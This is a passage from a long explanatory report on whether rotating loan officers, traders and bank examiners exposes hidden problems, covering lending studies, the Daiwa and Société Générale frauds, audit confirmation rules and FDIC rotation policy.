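| Maternity leave | −1.0 | no clear change | +0.8 | +8.5 |
| Dismissal | −1.8 | no clear change | +0.9 | +12.3 |
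| Resignation | −0.7 (weak evidence) | no clear change | +1.2 | no clear change |

The loss of soft information was clearest when officers fell sick. Their clients became more likely to borrow from other banks, which evidently thought many of them creditworthy. Clients with small loans or poor credit scores lost the most access to credit, while hard information partly protected the others. Officers taking maternity leave had months to prepare, and their clients applied for somewhat more loans in the month before the leave began. Officers who resigned had usually accepted a job at another bank. They had a few weeks to brief a replacement and a reputation to protect in a small industry.

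Drexler and Schoar conclude that a departure does less harm when the officer has time and a reason to pass on what she knows. This is plausible, but the contrast between resignation and sickness is weaker than it looks. Only 15 officers resigned, and the difference between the effects of resignation and sickness on new lending is well within the margin of error. Missed payments rose at least as much after resignations as after any other kind of departure.

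Dismissals look more like the discovery of concealed problems. After the bank fired an officer, her replacement gave a smaller share of new loans to borrowers already in default, a change that did not follow other departures. Approvals also fell by nearly 10 points more for the fired officer's long-standing clients. Drexler and Schoar suspect that some of these officers had been renewing loans to hide earlier mistakes. A replacement could see from the payment records which clients were in default. But the bank had chosen whom to fire, so these cases are weak evidence of what routine rotation would reveal.

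A scheduled rotation, like a resignation, comes with notice, so the officer has time to brief her successor. But if she is hiding something, she can use the briefing to explain it away. A bank that relies on the briefing to preserve soft information therefore makes the successor better informed but less independent.

The Chilean results also make bad news after a handover harder to interpret. Schoar told MIT News that the way a bank treats customers affects their observed credit quality. If a shopkeeper pays an officer she knows but falls behind with a stranger, the new officer will report a weak borrower, and the bank's managers may conclude that the previous officer concealed the weakness when the handover itself caused it.

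Reassignments can affect borrowers who keep the same officer. *Loan Officer Specialization and Credit Defaults* studied a bank where a wave of early retirements redistributed borrowers among the remaining staff. This left some officers less specialized by industry, and default rates rose among the borrowers they already had. Default rates fell among the existing borrowers of officers who became more specialized. A rotation policy that ignores industry could therefore weaken an officer's judgment across her whole portfolio.

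### Reconciling India with Argentina

The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Hertzberg and colleagues tested whether officers reported honestly on firms they already knew, while the Indian study tested whether officers chose and followed up borrowers carefully. Rotation could make officers at the same bank report more honestly but take less care with borrowers.

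The rest of the difference probably depends on what a successor could verify. The Argentine successor could check accounts and interest payments. The Indian successor inherited a farmer's name, a sum and a due date, with at most a record of earlier loans. When the farmer defaulted, she could not tell what her predecessor had known or how carefully her predecessor had investigated. Rotation can discipline an officer only on matters her successor can check, and on other matters it may tempt her to leave the consequences to someone else.

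Another difference between the banks is that careers at the Indian bank depended mainly on years of service, so its officers may have feared exposure less. That might explain weaker discipline overall, but not why they lent less often to past defaulters as a move approached. They evidently did so because they cared about what a successor could prove.

A direct test would compare the effects of rotation on well and poorly documented loans at one bank. No study from 2021 to 2026 appears to have done this. The closest recent work is *Labor turnover and bank risk* (2022), an earlier version of the Brazilian study by Norden and colleagues. It found faster loan growth at banks with higher staff turnover and attributed this partly to lost institutional memory. Turnover can't settle the question because employees who quit may not fear a successor's report as rotated employees do.

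More paperwork might not have solved the Indian bank's problem. Bhowal and colleagues expect that if farmers had filed tax returns, officers would have assessed the returns properly but still neglected whatever they left out. Monthly payments would have given a successor something to check, but an officer could have kept the payments current by rolling over the loans until she left.

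## Daiwa's New York branch, where the trader kept the records

The New York branch of Daiwa Bank, one of Japan's larger banks, had plenty of records, unlike the Indian bank, where successors had almost none to check. But Toshihide Iguchi, a trader at the branch, controlled the records that should have shown his losses. He lost about $1.1 billion trading US Treasury securities without permission and hid the losses for 11 years. Branch managers, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and government examiners all looked at the branch in that time, but the losses came to light only when Iguchi confessed in July 1995.

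### How one man hid the losses

Daiwa hired Iguchi locally in 1976. By 1984 he ran both securities trading and custody, the safekeeping of securities for customers and the bank, according to *Reconsidering the Importance of Law in Japanese Corporate Governance* (Aronson, 2003). He also had some back-office duties, such as confirming trades and keeping records. Banks normally separate these jobs because a trader who controls custody can sell other people's securities to cover his losses.

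Daiwa's New York branch kept its Treasury securities in an account at another New York bank, Bankers Trust. The securities existed only as entries in that account, so nobody could count them in a vault. When Iguchi lost money, he sold securities from the account to cover the loss. Of the securities he sold, $377 million belonged to customers and the rest to Daiwa. Customers didn't notice because he always found the money to pay what they were owed.

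Bankers Trust sent the branch a correct statement every month. *Dark secret of Mr 52* (Usborne, 1995), citing the FBI's account, reports that the statements reached Iguchi first. He disposed of them and forged replacements on Bankers Trust stationery. The slips recording his secret sales also came to him, and he left those trades out of the books. The statement he submitted for the end of July 1995 showed $4.6 billion in securities, but Bankers Trust held $3.5 billion. An auditor who compared the branch's books with the forged statement would have found that they matched.

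Iguchi told the court that he first tried to hide a $50,000 loss in 1983, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Daiwa Trader Enters Guilty Plea, Implicates Bosses* (1995), but his lawyer had earlier described an initial loss of $200,000 in 1984. Iguchi went on to make some 30,000 unauthorized trades.

### New managers, same statements

In September 2000 the Osaka District Court ruled on a suit by Daiwa's shareholders against its directors, and Yamada translated a summary of the judgment in *The Daiwa Bank Case (1999)*. Branch staff inspected the custody balance monthly, internal auditors made extra inspections, and outside accountants audited it every three years. All of them compared the books with the custodian's statement, which Aronson calls a typical procedure, but they obtained the statement through Iguchi's own department.

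Daiwa also moved employees sent from Japan between responsibilities, but Iguchi, who forged the statements, was a local hire and stayed where he was. At least three managers ran the branch and read his statements during the fraud, and the court found that each had checked the custody balance very inadequately. It ordered one of them to pay $530 million, which Aronson identifies as the amount the losses grew while that manager was in charge.

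The managers' failure is ambiguous evidence about rotation, however, because they were hiding weak controls from regulators and so had little reason to look for what those controls had missed. Iguchi said that in 1989 and 1992 the branch's management temporarily moved traders from its downtown office to its midtown one to keep regulators from discovering how loosely it supervised trading. The court also found that one manager had transferred traders to avoid a state inspection.

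One of Daiwa's statutory auditors, whom Japanese shareholders elect to monitor the directors, had a better chance of discovering the concealment. He visited New York in September 1993 and accompanied the outside accountants on their audit. The court held that he could have noticed that their method of confirming the balance was faulty, and that he failed to correct it. He brought a fresh view from head office, but the accountants he watched were checking a document that Iguchi had supplied.

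### What the examiners saw

From 1991, after a scandal at another foreign bank, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the New York State Banking Department jointly examined the branch every year. In 1992 they asked the branch to fix its main weakness, which was that Iguchi oversaw both the trading and the accounting for it. They criticized the branch's internal controls again in November 1993.

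According to the regulators' joint statement in the FDIC's *Regulators Terminate the U.S. Operations of Daiwa Bank, Ltd. Japan* (1995), senior managers told the Federal Reserve in writing that the branch had complied by separating custody from trading, but the branch carried on as before. In its notice of charges, the Federal Reserve (1995) alleged that Iguchi had kept control of custody and of some of the trading.

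Even a genuine separation of trading from record-keeping might have left the old losses hidden. Usborne reported that in October 1993 Iguchi officially gave up trading and moved to settlements, which handled the records. Really stopping would have made new losses harder to run up, but the move left him able to intercept the monthly statements. To expose the existing losses, the branch needed to take the records away from him.

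The examiners also had reason to distrust the branch. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee that Fed staff had prepared an enforcement action in 1993, when they first learned that the branch had deceived them on certain matters. They dropped it after Daiwa promised to address their concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Greenspan Admits Missing Daiwa 'Clues'*. Greenspan conceded that "more robust follow-up" might have uncovered the problem sooner. Usborne noted in *Greenspan admits Daiwa clues missed* (1995) that the examiners apparently never asked whether Iguchi's double role might be hiding a misuse of funds. They treated it as a poor arrangement that could lead to trouble later, although the trouble had already been going on for about eight years.

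### A confession, then a second cover-up

Iguchi's letter, dated July 17, reached Daiwa's president in Osaka on July 24, 1995. Iguchi later told the court he had feared that the hidden losses, combined with Japan's economic downturn, could threaten the bank. Usborne suggested that pressure from the Federal Reserve to split Iguchi's duties may have convinced him that discovery was close. If so, the threat of exposure eventually led him to confess, but nearly two years had passed since the supposed split, and Iguchi gave a different reason.

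An executive whom Daiwa sent to New York confirmed the substance of the confession within three days. Daiwa's president then decided to keep it secret from the US authorities. The branch manager forged further custody statements, and the branch filed a quarterly report with the Federal Reserve that included about $600 million of assets that did not exist. Daiwa reported the loss to the US authorities on September 18, eight weeks after the letter arrived.

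By then the review no longer concerned just one trader. If Daiwa had replaced Iguchi in August, it would have seen the account accurately, but an examiner who relied on the branch for statements would still have received forgeries. In early October Daiwa disclosed another old loss, of about $97 million, at its New York trust company. Managers there had hidden it from examiners by transferring it to affiliates abroad.

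In October 1995, US regulators changed how they obtained their evidence about Daiwa. They required an outside monitor for the custody business, with weekly reports, and arranged for the state to hire an accounting firm to verify every asset in the branch's care. Daiwa had to pay the firm, but the state's banking superintendent chose it. The regulators later ordered Daiwa to close its American operations. The bank pleaded guilty to 16 criminal charges and paid a $340 million fine, and Iguchi received a four-year prison sentence.

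### Two weeks away from the desk

Iguchi almost never took more than two or three days off at a time. His superiors had admired this as hard work. After his arrest, they concluded that he had feared someone would discover the false accounts in his absence.

In December 1996 the Federal Reserve asked the banks it supervised to require employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, to spend at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties. Its supervisory letter SR 96-37, *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), cites recent trading losses from illegal activity without naming Daiwa. The idea was not new, and the letter presents it as a basic principle worth repeating.

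The absence is useful only if someone else does the work. The Federal Reserve's revised attachment (2025) to the letter sets out several conditions:

- another employee must process the absent person's daily work;
- the absence must last long enough for all pending transactions to clear;
- the bank must cut off the absent person's remote access to its systems;
- colleagues must not carry out the absent person's instructions.

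A bank may rotate assignments instead of requiring leave. It should document any exceptions and tell its internal auditors about them. The guidance still applies in 2026. The Federal Reserve revised the attachment in October 2025, but only to remove references to reputational risk.

Whether a two-week leave rule would have caught Iguchi depends on when he was away and who replaced him, which the rule does not specify. Bankers Trust sent its statements monthly, so a stand-in who arrived on a random date and stayed for 14 days would have had slightly less than an even chance of receiving one. Iguchi could have lowered that chance by choosing his own dates. As head of custody, he might also have left a subordinate in charge, who could have put the statement on his desk unopened. But interest regularly fell due on securities he had already sold, and a stand-in who tried to pay it from the account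 would have found the securities missing. The Osaka court considered Daiwa's lack of compulsory holidays and declined to call it negligence by the directors.

### Kerviel's missing holidays

Required absence seems better suited to the fraud that Société Générale, a large French bank, discovered in January 2008. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in Paris, had secretly bet on stock indexes, and his positions reached €49 billion that month. Closing them left the bank with an overall loss of €4.9 billion. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, describes the 947 fictitious trades he entered that seemed to offset the real ones.

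Kerviel did not control the outside records, so he timed his fictitious trades to avoid them. He favored trades with start dates far in the future, because banks customarily confirmed these only a few days before they started. He canceled each one before anybody sought confirmation, then replaced it with another. If a stand-in had run his book for two weeks, some of those trades would probably have come up for confirmation, and the supposed counterparty would have denied them. But a fictitious trade starting a month later could have gone undetected during the same absence, so the Federal Reserve's condition about pending transactions matters more than the number of weeks.

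A helper could also have kept the deception going. The inspectors found signs that a trading assistant, who had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, was colluding with Kerviel, but they could not question him because of the criminal investigation.

Kerviel's superior formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave four times in 2006 and 2007 but accepted his explanations, which repeatedly referred to his father's death. Kerviel took only four days off in 2007. ENN's *Kerviel says SocGen must have known of his trades* quotes him telling investigators that this alone should have alerted his managers, since a trader who takes no holiday does not want anyone else to see his book. He had an interest in blaming his managers. The bank's inspectors, who had the opposite interest, ranked the missing leave below other warnings, such as his implausibly high profits and large unexplained cash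 flows.

The same report describes a newcomer who had good evidence and did not use it. Kerviel's immediate manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody took over for two and a half months. By late March, Kerviel had built up €5.5 billion of hidden positions. The new manager who arrived in April could consult a database of every trade made that day, which the inspectors believe would have revealed the fraud. He knew little about trading and relied on his traders' answers instead. In November he learned that Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel dealt, was asking about Kerviel's activity, including purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. Eurex was an independent source, but the manager did not follow up. A routine check on the capital needed to cover trading partners' possible defaults finally exposed the positions.

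### Asking the custodian

The Osaka court held that Daiwa's managers should have asked Bankers Trust for the balance without going through the custody department, and that no other method was sufficient without this one. When Daiwa did so, the $1.1 billion gap was obvious. The check would have worked whether or not Iguchi was on holiday, and however recently the person asking had arrived.

A replacement for Iguchi could have discovered the concealment by taking over the incoming statements or by comparing the branch's figures with Bankers Trust's. A new manager who did neither would have been no better able to discover it than the old one, and the same would be true of a new reviewer who saw only records that an AI system had produced.

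Auditors call such a direct request "confirmation." In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for audits of listed companies, replaced its decades-old standard on confirmation with *AS 2310* (2023). The new standard applies to audits of financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. According to the Federal Register (2023) notice, it adds a requirement that auditors confirm cash held by third parties with those parties, or obtain equally relevant and reliable evidence by directly accessing information from an outside source. Auditors must also send the requests and receive the replies themselves, so that the company cannot intercept either.

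The new requirement would close the gap that Iguchi used, but only for auditors checking cash and cash equivalents. Treasury securities count as cash equivalents only when they are close to maturity. The requirement does not cover bank examiners, who may still see a custodian's statement only after the bank has handled it.

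## American banks examined in turn by state and federal agencies

State and federal examiners inspected Daiwa's New York branch together every year. At thousands of smaller American banks, they alternate visits. Economists have used this arrangement to study what happens when a different examiner looks at the same bank. Their studies are the largest body of evidence on changing bank examiners, but in them the agency changes along with the person.

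### Taking turns on a fixed schedule

An American bank can get its charter, or license to operate, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to one federal agency. That agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the FDIC, which insures deposits. After the Riegle Act of 1994, federal agencies could accept a state examination in place of their own. The aim was to spare banks two examinations in one year, not to catch concealed problems. Banks are examined every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are smaller.

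Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the CAMELS ratings from 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. (The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2014, but these figures come from the April 2013 version.) Banks choose their charters, so differences in ratings between banks under different regulators could reflect the kinds of banks each regulator attracts as well as the regulators' habits. The alternating schedule largely avoids this problem. Banks get federal examinations when they are due, whether they are healthy or struggling, so federal and state examiners should, on average, see banks in the same condition. The researchers compared each bank's federal ratings with its own state ratings and adjusted for changes in the wider economy.

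The alternating schedule excludes the most troubled banks. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination stay on it, and a bank that falls to 3 gets closer attention. The schedule also excludes federally chartered banks, which include most of the largest.

### Federal downgrades and state upgrades

Federal examiners rated the same bank about 0.1 points worse than state examiners did on the five-point scale. The gap was widest for the quality of management, where examiners rely most on judgment, and narrowest for liquidity. Ratings seldom change, so the gap is easier to see in the changes. The table shows what share of the changes federal examiners made.

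| Agencies taking turns | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of downgrades to 3 or worse | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and states | 73% | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC and states | 60% | 69% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 69% | 45% |

Agarwal and colleagues say federal examiners downgrade banks almost twice as often as state examiners, but the ratio in their own counts is about 1.6 overall, 2.7 for the Federal Reserve and 1.5 for the FDIC.

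State examiners then partly reversed the federal downgrades. In banks followed from a federal examination onward, ratings worsened on average by about 0.07 points at that examination and improved by about 0.05 at the next state examination. In an earlier draft of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had instead written that state regulators did not appear to overturn federal decisions systematically.

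These results suggest that a change of examiner isn't enough by itself to bring out bad news. Every examination in the alternating program brings such a change, so if it were enough, state examiners should have downgraded banks after a federal examination about as often as federal examiners did after a state one. The comparison isn't quite even, because a thorough federal examiner may leave less for the next one to find. But whether the new examiner was state or federal evidently mattered a great deal.

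Compared with federal examiners, state examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high and house prices were weak. Agarwal and colleagues infer that state examiners were protecting local jobs and lending. State examiners were also more lenient in states that spent less of their budget on training. The researchers found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by the banks. States whose examiners more often moved to financial firms were, if anything, stricter. If concern for the local economy is the main cause of leniency, replacing one state examiner with another would do little to reduce it, since both work for the same department.

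### Lenient states and failing banks

States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures. A failure rate one standard deviation higher went with a gap about 40% wider. Individual banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners had were also more likely to fall later to a rating of 4 or 5, which regulators treat as the mark of a problem bank. An increase of one standard deviation in the past gap raised that likelihood by about 40%.

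Agarwal and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that lenient state examiners delayed corrective action until banks were in serious trouble. This is plausible, but a weak local economy could produce the same pattern by both making state examiners lenient and causing banks to fail. The researchers acknowledge that they can't show cause and effect here.

A later study that comes closer to showing cause and effect, *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), found that strict supervision led to more bank failures. It used the alternating schedule to compare banks under stricter and more lenient supervision at the start of the 2008 financial crisis. At the end of 2007, banks expecting a federal examiner and banks expecting a state one had nearly identical ratings, capital and bad loans. Strict supervision then raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, a large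 effect given the average of 3.4%. Among the 116 banks that failed, it brought failure forward by more than a year.

Both findings can be true, because leniency in good years may let losses grow, while strictness in a crisis leads regulators to close banks that are already insolvent. A state's failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how well its examiners find problems.

### Were the extra bad loans hidden?

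After a federal examination, banks also reported more nonperforming loans, which are loans at least 90 days overdue or on which the bank has stopped counting unpaid interest as income. Their share of all loans rose by 0.038 percentage points from an average of 1.16%. For a bank with $100 million in loans, that is $38,000 on top of about $1.16 million. The main measure of capital rose by 0.066 percentage points from an average of 16.1%, though the statistical evidence for this increase is weaker. Profits fell slightly, and lending did not measurably change.

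Suppose a bank has lent $1 million to a property developer. In one case, the developer stopped paying months ago, and the bank lent it more money so that the loan would look current. A federal examiner traces the payments and makes the bank report the loan as bad. In another case, the developer pays on time, but its building is half empty. The state examiner accepted the loan last year, but the federal examiner, who has no additional information, insists that full repayment is unlikely. Reported bad loans rise by $1 million in both cases, but only in the first did the examiner uncover a hidden problem.

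Corrections to old accounts help to distinguish losses a bank had underreported from loans that went bad later. Every American bank files a quarterly financial statement, known as a call report, with its regulators. If a bank revises its December report in May, the revision should reflect its condition in December, not loans that went bad in the spring. *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams* (Gunther and Moore, 2002) compares original and revised versions of 25,514 year-end reports from 1996 to 1998. Examinations often led banks to restate their results to show more trouble than they had first reported, even at highly rated banks where problems were only starting. Gunther and Moore point out that revisions capture only part of what examiners find, because many findings go into the next report instead.

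Correia and colleagues found that revisions became more likely after an on-site examination, especially a federal one. Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, found that strict regulators were more likely to enforce restatements, particularly before downturns and at banks with riskier assets. According to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, these regulators concentrated on errors that had inflated banks' capital, and the researchers argue that even a small forced restatement means regulators had detected a material error.

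This is good evidence that examiners get missing losses recorded in banks' accounts. It is weaker evidence that strict examiners detect more, since a lenient examiner might notice the same error and let it pass. It is also little evidence of motive, because a bank's allowance for future loan losses is an estimate and can be sincerely optimistic. *Financial statements and reality* found that banks with emerging difficulties often underreport them significantly, "intentionally or not."

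The introduction of the alternating schedule provides another test. Before it, both agencies examined many state-chartered banks in every cycle; afterward, these banks had a federal examiner only every other time. Agarwal and colleagues compared 1,033 banks, using similar federally chartered institutions as a benchmark. Once the agencies began taking turns, ratings improved by 0.08 points and reported nonperforming loans fell by 0.15 percentage points. Banks probably left some bad loans unrecorded, or examiners accepted judgments that a federal colleague would have challenged, since less frequent federal exams are unlikely to have made borrowers more reliable. Having the stricter examiner every time seems to have uncovered problems better than taking turns.

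Nonperforming loans, costs and profits began to shift in the two quarters before a federal visit, so banks may have adjusted before the examiner arrived. Agarwal and colleagues call this "window-dressing," but if banks were reporting more bad loans in advance, their behavior looks more like that of the Argentine loan officers who downgraded firms before a successor could. The researchers don't report the estimates in the 2013 version of their paper, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

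None of these measures is fully independent of the examiner. Correia and colleagues observe that "hard information is itself partly produced by supervision," because examiners make troubled banks recognize losses. A rise in reported bad loans therefore doesn't prove that the examiner who demanded it was right. Strict supervision also appears to have reduced the FDIC's losses when a bank failed, perhaps because the accounts were more accurate or the bank was closed sooner, but perhaps because regulators were closing healthier banks. Better evidence would be how much the developer repaid, or a visit to the half-empty building.

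### The luck of the draw

Ratings also vary from one examiner to another within the same agency. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) studied 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020, all at banks on the alternating schedule. They predicted each rating from the bank's finances, its home state and the date, then calculated how far each examiner's ratings typically departed from the prediction. Examiners who were tough on other banks also tended to be tough on the next one, although the banks assigned to them were no worse than those assigned to others.

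After correcting for chance, the researchers estimated that toughness varied among examiners with a standard deviation of 0.135 points. The average difference between federal and state examiners in the same data was only 0.07 points. Toughness varied about as much among federal examiners as among state examiners.

In a simulation, 4.2% of banks that would otherwise get a rating of 2 got a 3 or worse purely because of the examiner assigned to them, and 5.0% got a 1. The chance of a 3 or worse rose to 13.7% for banks assigned an examiner from the toughest quarter. In the actual data, 7.9% of banks rated 2 had fallen to 3 or worse by the next examination, so a large part of such downgrades could come from the change of examiner. The exact share is uncertain because the simulation relies on an assumption about how close banks were to the border between ratings.

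Agarwal and colleagues express the problem with a formula. If the right rating for a bank is Z*, an examiner gives Z* + b + e, where b is the average error across examiners and e is the individual examiner's departure from that average, with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared error is then b² + σ². Rotating examiners changes neither term at any single examination, but it keeps a bank from being rated with the same e for years, which is a point in favor of rotation.

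On the same figures, the difference in toughness between two randomly chosen examiners has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.135, or about 0.19 points, which is more than twice the average gap between the agencies. A regulator who sees a rating worsen just after a new examiner arrives should therefore consider how the newcomer has rated other banks before concluding that the predecessor missed something.

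When chance assignment to a tougher examiner made a bank's rating one point worse, the bank raised its main capital ratio by 1.8 percentage points within a year, and its loan growth fell by almost 10 points. The worse rating did not significantly change reported bad loans. This suggests that tougher examiners differ from others more in how harshly they judge a bank than in how many problems they find, although in a year a bank could have written off some of the bad loans an examiner found.

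It also lowered the bank's next rating by 0.6 points, an improvement. Banks evidently responded by becoming safer, so some of the state upgrades that follow federal downgrades may reflect real repairs rather than a reversal of the federal decision.

Still, when an examiner rated a bank worse than its finances implied, the bank's existing loans tended to deteriorate over the following months. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, had received an overall rating of 3 because its management was rated 3, although every other component was rated 2. But examiners who departed furthest from the predicted ratings were no better at anticipating trouble. The management rating made up about half of the overall rating on average, and reducing its weight to 29% slightly improved predictions of loan problems. Irrelevant experience also influenced examiners, who were more likely to give a bank a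 bad rating if they had just given one to another bank.

### No direct test of changing the examiner

No study appears to have tested directly whether replacing an individual bank examiner reveals problems that the previous one missed or kept quiet about. In the state-federal research, the employer, training and incentives change along with the examiner. *Noisy Experts?* uses changes of examiner to measure disagreement, but does not compare banks that got a new examiner with banks that kept the old one. Rules for individual supervisors, such as a five-year limit on leading the examination of a large bank, therefore rest on evidence from other settings, mainly studies of loan officers.

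Evidence on auditors, who also review banks from outside, gives some support for keeping the same reviewer in place. Bhat, Desai and colleagues found in *Audit Partners and Loan Loss Provisioning* that American bank holding companies set aside more for loan losses the longer the same audit partner stayed, especially at public and small companies. They suggest that partners become more conservative as they get to know a client. Examiners could learn in the same way, but an audit partner works for a firm that the client pays, and larger allowances are not always more accurate.

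*Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover* (Alix, 2026) reports a survey in which 35% of bank leaders considered their latest examiner less experienced than those in previous years, rising to 42% at banks supervised mainly by the FDIC. These are bankers' opinions, and the turnover came from staff cuts and departures, not scheduled rotation.

A direct test seems feasible because the confidential records name the lead examiner at each examination. Researchers could compare, within one agency, a new lead examiner's first visit to a bank with a visit by a returning one. If newcomers find hidden problems, banks should revise their earlier call reports more often after a newcomer's visit, even when the newcomer is no tougher at other banks than the examiner she replaced.

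## Rotation rules at the three US federal bank regulators

The three federal agencies that supervise American banks all limit how long one person may lead the supervision of a large bank, usually to five years. The FDIC exempts its case managers, though they review examiners' reports and can change them before the bank receives them. Since 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has pressed the FDIC to consider rotating the case managers of its large banks. The FDIC refused, and neither agency has measured whether case managers who stay for years do any harm.

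### Who has to move

Most of the rules concern the examiner-in-charge, who leads the work at one bank. The limits in the table come from three GAO reports: *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), which covers the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC); *Bank Supervision* (2020), which covers the FDIC; and *Bank Supervision* (2024), which covers all three agencies.

| Agency | Role | Limit |
|---|---|---|
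| OCC | Examiner-in-charge of a large bank | 5 years, then a different bank |
| OCC | Team lead for one area of risk at a large bank | 10 years, then a different position, possibly at the same bank |
| OCC | Deputy comptroller, who oversees several large banks | None |
| Federal Reserve | Central point of contact for a large or foreign bank | Generally 5 years |
| FDIC | Examiner-in-charge of a large bank | 5 years, then at least 2 years away from that bank |
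| FDIC | Examiner-in-charge of a small bank | 2 consecutive examinations |
| FDIC | Case manager | None |

The FDIC generally considers a bank "large" if it has at least $10 billion in assets, while the other two agencies use a threshold of about $100 billion.

Under the OCC's ten-year limit, someone who has led the credit risk team at a bank for ten years can still lead the asset management team at the same bank for another ten. Deputy comptrollers had no limit, although their average tenure in 2019 was only about three and a half years. OCC staff who supervise large banks told GAO that bankers sometimes bypassed the examiners and went to these executives. Six of the 69 staff interviewed said that some executives preferred to deal with the bank themselves and might not tell the examiners about it. A bank that dislikes a new lead examiner's questions may therefore still be able to go to an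 executive it already knows.

In 2019, the FDIC formalized its largely informal practice of rotating examiners at small banks. The rule counts examinations instead of years, so an examiner can stay longer at a bank that the FDIC examines less often.

### The reviewer who stays

An FDIC examiner-in-charge drafts the report on a bank and proposes its CAMELS ratings. A case manager in the regional office then decides whether the evidence supports them. She can revise the ratings with her superiors' approval, but she must discuss significant changes with the examiner-in-charge. The regional director or a deputy settles any remaining disagreement. Afterward, the case manager writes the letter that accompanies the report and follows up on the bank's response. For a large bank, she is also a primary point of contact and coordinates all communication.

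Suppose an examiner concludes that a bank's property loans are riskier than the bank admits and proposes downgrading its asset quality rating from last year's 2 to a 3. The case manager thinks the examiner sampled too few loans and restores the 2. She may be right, or she may be giving the benefit of the doubt to the bank's managers, whom she has known for eight years. Replacing the examiner would not settle the question, because the new examiner's report would go to the same case manager.

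The FDIC requires employees to rotate if their main task is continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining a bank, and if they also deal routinely with the bank's staff and work on site. In 2019 it explicitly excluded case managers, saying they work mainly off site or in support. GAO accepts that case managers aren't always on site but argues that their authority and regular contact with banks otherwise fit the FDIC's criteria.

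### What examiners told GAO

GAO's 2024 review followed the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023. GAO chose 60 institutions, 20 supervised by each agency, and studied how examiners had communicated 546 concerns to them. It also interviewed 109 examiners who had worked on ten of those institutions, four of which the FDIC supervised.

Examiners at two of those four said managers had substantially changed or deleted their findings without asking them. One examiner-in-charge learned that findings were missing only after seeing the final report that the FDIC shared with the bank. At another institution, managers had added a violation of law without explaining it or supporting it in the workpapers, the files in which examiners keep their analysis. Examiners at two institutions also described biased behavior by case managers, including informal meetings with banks that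 may have been inappropriate.

At the OCC and the Federal Reserve, managers, examiners and specialists meet to discuss findings at large banks before the agency finalizes them. The FDIC did not require such meetings. GAO recommended that the FDIC require them for large banks and consider requiring those banks' case managers to rotate. The FDIC generally agreed with the first recommendation but rejected the second.

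GAO's draft asked the FDIC to require all case managers to rotate. The final version asks the FDIC only to consider a requirement, and only for case managers at banks under continuous examination, where staff work on one bank throughout the year. GAO conceded that a requirement for all case managers could be onerous because the FDIC supervises so many small banks. In March 2024 it supervised 2,853 of them, compared with 55 institutions under continuous examination.

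### Why the FDIC refused

Doreen Eberley, who directed the FDIC's supervision division, set out its objections in a letter of October 11, 2024, which GAO printed with the review. She argued that case managers help guard against regulatory capture because they check the work of examiners who spend far more time with the bank. Case managers visit a bank only for an occasional meeting and oversee more than 26 banks each on average, so they have less opportunity to grow close to any one bank.

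The average is weak evidence about the case managers in dispute. About 98% of the institutions that the FDIC supervised were outside the continuous program, so the figure mostly reflects case managers who were responsible for many small banks. A case manager responsible for a few large banks could know those banks' managers well.

Eberley also pointed to the other people who review a report. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets or a rating of 3 or worse get additional review, as does any bank whose rating changes during the process. Analysts in Washington also look at the large banks, and state supervisors share responsibility for the banks the FDIC supervises. These reviews make it harder for one case manager to protect a bank from a bad rating. They seem less useful when a case manager softens the wording of a finding or talks an examiner out of it, because later reviewers may never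 learn of the original finding.

Her most practical objection concerned continuity. Examiners-in-charge already rotate, so a long-serving case manager is often the person who remembers what the FDIC told the bank four years ago. The FDIC could lose that knowledge if it rotated both, especially if they left together. It could reduce the loss by moving them in different years, an option neither agency discusses in the published exchange.

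Eberley added that the OCC and the Federal Reserve have no position equivalent to the FDIC's case manager, and that this made GAO's comparison unclear. GAO had compared case managers with people "in similar roles," meaning the OCC's examiners-in-charge and the Federal Reserve's central points of contact. She was right that the match is loose. The OCC's examiner-in-charge runs the examination, whereas the FDIC's case manager reviews it. The FDIC already rotates the people who run its examinations.

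In reply, GAO acknowledged that its 2020 review had treated case managers as a safeguard against captured examiners. It had since concluded from later interviews that the managers could be captured too.

### Interviews without outcomes

Eberley complained that GAO had relied on individual examiners and had not asked the regional managers involved for their side. A case manager might have removed a finding because the evidence was poor. Favoritism also doesn't explain the added violation well, since it made the report harsher on the bank.

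GAO had promised the examiners anonymity. Several feared retaliation, and a law firm's report for the FDIC's board had recently examined allegations of harassment and misconduct at the agency. GAO therefore withheld the details from FDIC management, though it later asked managers general questions. The promise probably made examiners more candid, but it also prevented the people they accused from responding.

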